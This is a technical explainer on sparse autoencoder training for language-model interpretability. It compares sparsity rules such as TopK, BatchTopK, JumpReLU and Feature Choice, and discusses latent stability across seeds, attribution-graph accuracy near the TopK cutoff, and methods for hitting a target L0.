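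There are other reasons for caution. Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of each text before encoding them, although the dictionaries had learned to reconstruct single tokens. Some latents should drop out, because a latent for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word. Two published tables also disagree on the sensitivity of the widest dictionary at $k=128$, with one listing 0.585 and the other 0.454. Only the lower figure fits the averages above. If the higher one were right, the other two settings at that width would have to average 0.56, and raising $k$ would not have reduced sensitivity there.

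The researchers set $k$ themselves, so the decline is evidence of a causal effect of $k$. The evidence about crowding at the cutoff is weaker. A training loss that widened the gap halved the share of near-ties, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error, and sensitivity fell further. Another loss, which kept active latents ranked above their competitors in the paraphrase, raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts but left near-ties as common as before. On Gemma 2 9B, this second loss made no difference.

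### Whether the same latents come back

If a latent reflects something in the language model, retraining from another random start should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed and matched each latent with a partner in the other dictionary. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In a TopK dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, about 30% of latents were shared. In one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and 35% still had no counterpart after eight more seeds.

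The shared fraction fell as $k$ or the width increased. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same effect of $k$ in GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents. They call a latent "stable" if it recurs in at least 95% of other runs and "unstable" if it recurs in at most 5%.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
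| JumpReLU | 29 | 84% | 62% | 5% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |

The dictionary's design matters as much as its L0. JumpReLU explained 90% of the variance with clearly more stable latents than TopK, and their stability hardly changed with L0. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main TopK setting ($k=64$) were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

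Shared latents tend to be easier to describe, but some unshared latents are easy to describe too. One unshared latent in Paulo and Belrose responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A single dictionary can therefore miss latents that people would find sensible. Density also doesn't reliably predict whether a latent is shared. The rarest latents were usually unshared and the most frequent ones usually shared, but many unshared latents fired more often than the average shared one.

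Checking whether latents are stable across training seeds is a useful check on their descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Some latents still got high description scores, presumably because they responded to particular tokens, but very few were stable. They also found that unstable latents matter less for prediction. This evidence is causal because they deleted latents and measured the effect, removing four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in firing rates.

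A latent can be stable across runs and still be wrong. If L0 is too low, the training objective rewards mixing correlated features in every run, so separate runs could learn the same wrong latents. The high stability of sparse dictionaries is therefore weak evidence for a low L0.

### Latents near the cutoff and the model's output

Latents near the cutoff also make it harder to trace how a model computes its answer. An attribution graph estimates how much each active latent at one layer affects the latents at a later layer. It uses derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes, and usually assumes that the same latents stay active.

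Li tested this assumption on five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, whose activations can shrink smoothly to zero, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

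Applying the TopK rule again after adding the predicted changes makes the forecast much more accurate. For one pair of dictionaries on Pythia-70M, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is an exact forecast and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

The cutoff also explains much of the disagreement between seeds. Li rewrote the latents of one dictionary as combinations of latents from another. These combinations reproduced 85% of an attribution graph when drawn from all the latents in the second dictionary, but 47% when drawn from only its active ones. Adding the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, while adding a random 10% recovered 11%. So two dictionaries can contain much of the same information even if different latents are active on a given token.

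The forecasts with the updated selection predicted the latents better than the ordinary graph did, but they predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put both sets of forecast activations back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 with the updated selection, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents switch on or off, the reconstruction moves further than the model's real activation vector, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. The test held that error fixed, so the excess remained. A latent switching on just above the cutoff may therefore be weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

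## Training a dictionary towards a chosen sparsity pattern

A training rule sets the cutoff that makes these latents unstable, and other rules set it differently. TopK compares the scores of all latents on one token, which form a row of the activation matrix. A rule can instead compare one latent's scores on many tokens, which form a column, or pool all the scores in a batch.

The three small matrices used earlier to explain counting show what each kind of rule permits. Matrix B, where only one latent fires, satisfies a limit of one latent per token. Matrix C, where only one token has activations, satisfies a limit of one token per latent. Both satisfy a limit of eight activations for the whole batch. Only matrix A, where every token has its own latent, satisfies both the per-token and per-latent limits. A per-token rule, which limits only the rows, therefore doesn't constrain latent densities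 and can produce both dead and dense latents in the same dictionary.

| What the rule constrains | Methods | Status in 2026 | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per input (rows) | k-sparse autoencoders (2014), TopK (2024) | TopK in use | Densities |
| Inputs per latent (columns) | Penalty on average firing rate (2000s), lifetime winner-take-all (2014), Feature Choice (2024) | History | L0 of each token |
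| Total activations in a batch | BatchTopK, Mutual Choice (2024) | BatchTopK in use | Densities and L0 of each token |
| Mean L0, through a penalty | L1 (2023), JumpReLU (2024) | JumpReLU in use | Densities and L0 of each token |
| Rows and columns together | Sparse filtering (2011), ideal targets (2014) | History | Reconstruction error |

### Limits on rows

The TopK rule predates its use on language models by ten years. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept the $k$ largest activations for each image, set the rest to zero, and backpropagated the error only through those $k$ units. When $k$ was low, such as 15 on handwritten digits, some units died. Early in training, a few units each came to respond to a group of similar images. Those units kept being selected and improving, while the others were never updated. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started at $k=100$, lowered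 it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, and held it there.

Dead latents remain a problem in current designs. In *SynthSAEBench*, they became more common in BatchTopK dictionaries at an L0 of 15, and especially in Matryoshka ones, even with an auxiliary loss to revive them. These latents still fired occasionally, but much too rarely to be detected within the window used to define "dead".

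When training leaves densities unconstrained, some latents can also fire too often. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents with densities above 10% in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries than in Gated ones, and at least as many in TopK as in JumpReLU. The share of these latents was close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries.

### Limits on columns

Early sparse autoencoders often used a penalty on each unit's average activation $\hat\rho_i$, which grows as it moves away from a target $\rho$:

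$$\lambda\sum_i\left[\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i}\right]$$

The formula suits units whose activation lies between 0 and 1. A ReLU unit can have an average above 1, which makes the second logarithm undefined. The formula also permits matrix C, since it doesn't require any single input to have a sparse code. Makhzani and Frey (2014) add in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* that the penalty works only for some targets and that a suitable $\lambda$ is often very hard to find.

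Lifetime winner-take-all sets each unit's firing rate directly. It ranks the unit's activations across the batch, keeps the largest few percent, and sets the others to zero. The decoder reconstructs the inputs from the remaining activations, and the error flows back only through them. Every unit keeps some activations in every batch, so none can go without updates for long.

Feature Choice (Ayonrinde, 2024) applies the same procedure to language-model activations but can give each latent a different quota. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* introduces both this design and Mutual Choice, which keeps the largest scores in the whole batch. Mutual Choice is nearly the same as BatchTopK, which appeared at about the same time.

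### One batch under four rules

Suppose a dictionary has four latents, for nouns, plurals, French and chess, and a batch of eight tokens produces these scores:

| Token | Noun | Plural | French | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| maison | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| rook | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| were | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ran | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| of | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
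| the | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four tokens are nouns, "dogs" and "were" are plural, "maison" is French, and "rook" is a chess piece. That makes eight correct activations, and the remaining non-zero scores are noise. Each rule may keep eight activations:

- TopK with $k=1$ goes along each row and keeps the highest score.
- Lifetime winner-take-all goes down each column and keeps the highest 25%, or two scores.
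- Feature Choice also goes down each column, but with quotas of 4, 2, 1 and 1. These come from dividing eight activations in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and rounding.
- BatchTopK keeps the eight highest scores in the table.

| Rule | Noun | Plural | French | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | dogs, river, maison, rook | dogs, were | maison | rook |
| TopK | dogs, river, maison, rook, ran, of, the | were | – | – |
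| Lifetime winner-take-all | dogs, river | dogs, were | maison, river | rook, ran |
| Feature Choice | dogs, river, maison, rook | dogs, were | maison | rook |
| BatchTopK | dogs, river, maison, rook, the | dogs, were | maison | – |

TopK makes the noun latent dense and leaves the French and chess latents silent. If every batch looked like this one, those two would die. Lifetime winner-take-all keeps all four latents alive, but the noun latent misses half the nouns and the two rare latents each fire on a wrong token. BatchTopK makes one mistake because it compares scores across latents, and the noun latent's noise on "the" is stronger than the chess latent's correct score on "rook". A column rule compares scores only within each latent, so a latent with low scores can still fire. JumpReLU also allows this because each latent has its own threshold, and it doesn't impose a quota.

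Feature Choice makes no errors in this example because each latent's quota matches the number of tokens in the batch that it should fire on. If the batch contained no French, the French latent would still fire once, on the highest-scoring token. If the batch came from a French novel, the latent would fire on only one of the many French tokens. Large, well-shuffled batches reduce both errors.

### Equal or Zipf-like densities

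Giving every latent the same firing quota suits language badly, because a few features are common and most are rare. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 50, each latent would fire on 0.31% of tokens. Covering a feature that occurs on 5% of tokens would take at least 17 latents. A latent for a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would have to fire 305 times in those tokens, so at least 304 of its firings would be wrong.

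Ayonrinde therefore assumes that densities follow a version of Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies. The latent with the $i$-th highest density gets a quota of

$$m_i\propto\frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

tokens per batch. For GPT-2-sized activations, the best fit had $\alpha\approx1$ and $\beta\approx6.8$. On one of OpenAI's released dictionaries, the curve fitted the measured densities with an $R^2$ of 0.982, or 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired less than the curve predicts.

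The paper treats this shortfall as a defect. It calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as predicted, and it adds an auxiliary loss that trains such latents on the reconstruction error. This loss is reasonable if the law extends to the rarest features, but those features may be rarer than the law implies. *SynthSAEBench* also assumes a Zipf-like law, but with an exponent of 0.5, which gives a much flatter curve.

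With 16,384 latents, a mean L0 of 50 and the fitted parameters, these quotas imply that the densest latent fires on 83% of tokens, the hundredth densest on 6%, and the rarest on 0.04%. The 58 latents with densities above 10% supply 28% of mean L0. A Zipf-like rule thus builds dense latents into the dictionary, whereas the frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 discourages them. They can't both be the right default for the same model, and nobody has compared them directly.

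Ayonrinde trained dictionaries on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, first with Mutual Choice and then, optionally, with Feature Choice. At equal sparsity, both preserved the model's predictions better than TopK. Zipf-like quotas beat equal ones by more than 10% in loss recovered. This is the best evidence that equal densities are wrong for language, though part of the gap may come from the training order. Mutual Choice does not constrain feature densities, so if the equal-quota version also started from a Mutual Choice dictionary, equal quotas would have disrupted it more.

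The paper gives limited support for its claim about dead latents. In a dictionary of about 6,000 latents, neither Feature Choice nor TopK had any. The paper also lists 0% dead latents for dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, although the experiments it describes stop at 24,576 latents (32 times GPT-2's 768 dimensions).

Batch size is the obstacle at that scale. The published algorithm rounds quotas down, so a latent whose quota is below one gets no activations at all. In the example with 16,384 latents, the paper's batch of 1,536 tokens would leave about 6,400 latents with a quota of zero, and giving every latent at least one activation would take about 2,530 tokens. For 16 million latents and an L0 of 100, it would take more than two million. (In the GPT-2 experiments 0.8% of latents were active, which is enough to give every latent a quota of at least one.)

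### When latents stop describing parts

Column limits can also be too strict. Makhzani and Frey found that winner-take-all units trained on handwritten digits responded to tiny local marks when the firing rate was high, and to longer pen strokes, which were more useful for classification, when it was lower. At still lower rates, the units became "too global" and no longer split a digit into parts. In a version for larger images, too much lifetime sparsity produced features that were "too diverse and rare" and also failed to split the image into parts. The equivalent in a language model would be one latent for a whole phrase instead of several latents that can recombine in other phrases.

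This warning probably applies to L0 as much as to columns. When every unit has the same quota, mean L0 is the width multiplied by the firing rate, so cutting the rate of 1,000 units from 5% to 1% also cuts mean L0 from 50 to 10. The k-sparse experiments, which limited only rows, showed the same progression from local marks to strokes to overly global features as $k$ fell from 100 to 10.

### Limits on rows and columns together

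Sparse filtering, which Jiquan Ngiam and colleagues introduced in 2011, shapes rows and columns at once and has no reconstruction term. As Zennaro and Chen describe it, the algorithm multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix and takes a smoothed absolute value, which keeps every entry above zero. It then divides each column by the square root of its sum of squares, and does the same for each row. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of all the resulting entries.

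After the last division, the sum of a row is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}=\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

so training lowers the effective number of active units on each input. The column step is what rules out matrix B. Its silent latents all have the same tiny value on every token, and dividing by the column's length makes that value as large as the active latent's. Each row then has eight equal entries, which is the densest code possible.

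In *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning*, Romero, Radeva and Gatta (2014) trained a network to match a target output built for each batch. In the target, every input activates exactly one unit, and all units are active equally often. To build it, the algorithm goes through the inputs one by one and picks the unit whose score is highest after subtracting a penalty that grows each time that unit is picked.

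The paper states that the result satisfies both conditions exactly, but the printed rule doesn't guarantee this. With two units and four inputs that each score 0.9 on the first unit and 0.1 on the second, the rule selects the first unit three times and the second once. The method still worked well for images. With 1,600 units, a classifier trained on its features reached 56.6% accuracy on the STL-10 image set, compared with 53.5% for sparse filtering.

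Neither method is a good model for SAEs. Zennaro and Chen show that sparse filtering preserves little beyond which inputs point in similar directions, but a feature dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector. One active unit per input is also too few to represent a token that is a noun, plural and French.

### What trainers use now

Recent dictionaries constrain the number of active features per token, either exactly or on average, and put only mild pressure on how often each feature fires. *SynthSAEBench* describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, though Qwen-Scope uses TopK. He et al. chose JumpReLU for their Qwen3 dictionaries, citing earlier work in which it gave slightly better reconstruction at equal sparsity. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with the target-L0 and frequency penalties, and added a Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.

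The frequency penalty acts on the densest latents, and auxiliary losses act on those that have stopped firing. Together they trim both ends of the density histogram, while the data determines the middle. This seems a better compromise than quotas, which require knowing the right density for every latent.

### Hitting a target L0

L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries can reach a chosen L0 without trial and error if something adjusts the coefficient $\lambda$ during training.

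*SynthSAEBench* does this with an integral controller, which keeps changing $\lambda$ for as long as L0 misses its target. The controller multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor $m$ that starts at 1. At each step, it updates a running average of L0 (99% the old average, 1% the current batch) and compares this average $\bar\ell$ with the target $\ell^*$. If $\bar\ell$ is too high, it multiplies $m$ by $1+\Delta$, and if too low, by $1-\Delta$, where

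$$\Delta=0.0003\times g\times\tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar\ell-\ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 while L0 is moving towards the target, which prevents L0 from overshooting. If L0 stays 20% above the target, $\Delta$ is about 0.00029 and the penalty doubles in roughly 2,400 steps. A full training run has about 195,000 steps, so the penalty has plenty of time to settle.

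In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, the L0 of JumpReLU dictionaries plateaued near the true L0. A controller can hide this plateau, because if its target L0 were elsewhere, it would keep changing $\lambda$ until L0 left the plateau. Logging $m$ along with L0 would reveal the plateau as a long stretch in which the penalty changes a lot and L0 hardly moves.

The alternative is to put the target into the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this form, where $L_t$ is the L0 of token $t$:

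$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_t}{\ell^*}-1\right)^2$$

As printed, the formula applies to each token separately, which has a side effect. Averaged over tokens, it equals

$$\lambda\left[\left(\frac{\bar L}{\ell^*}-1\right)^2+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(L_t)}{(\ell^*)^2}\right]$$

The second term penalises differences in L0 between tokens. If the target is 50 and L0 has mean 50 and standard deviation 25, the penalty is $0.25\lambda$ even though the mean equals the target. Training therefore pushes the dictionary towards the same L0 on every token, as in TopK. Yin and colleagues apply the square to the average L0 instead, so the penalty depends only on the mean.

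Both versions need a smooth substitute for the count or for its slope, and this substitute can be inaccurate. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, one smooth count gave 190–209 when the actual L0 was 160. In another run, the smooth count matched the target even though almost every latent fired. They fixed the second problem with an extra penalty. For smaller errors, they measured the actual L0 after training, and if it was more than 1% off, they rescaled the target and trained again, up to three times. For example, if the target was 160 and the result was 168, the next run would aim for about 152.

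### Which histogram to check afterwards

The histogram worth checking first is the one that the training rule does not constrain. For TopK, that is the density histogram, since L0 is $k$ on every token. For Feature Choice, it is the L0 histogram, because quotas per latent allow some tokens to have no active latents and others to have hundreds. For BatchTopK, JumpReLU and any dictionary trained towards a target L0, both histograms are worth checking, because the target fixes only the sum of the densities.

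Both histograms should come from new text and from the encoder as it will be used. This matters most for methods that relax their sparsity rule after training. Makhzani and Frey removed the winner-take-all limit and used plain ReLU outputs, so a unit limited to 5% of inputs in training could fire on many more in use. For released dictionaries, a label such as "medium" gives only a target range. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* directs users to each dictionary's configuration file for the exact L0.

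If the density histogram has a large bar at zero, the next run could start with a higher $k$ or use a stronger auxiliary loss. If a few latents account for much of the mean L0, a frequency penalty is an option, but only after tests suggest that those latents are errors. If the L0 histogram shows many tokens with no active latents, this suggests that the thresholds are too high or the column limit is too strict.
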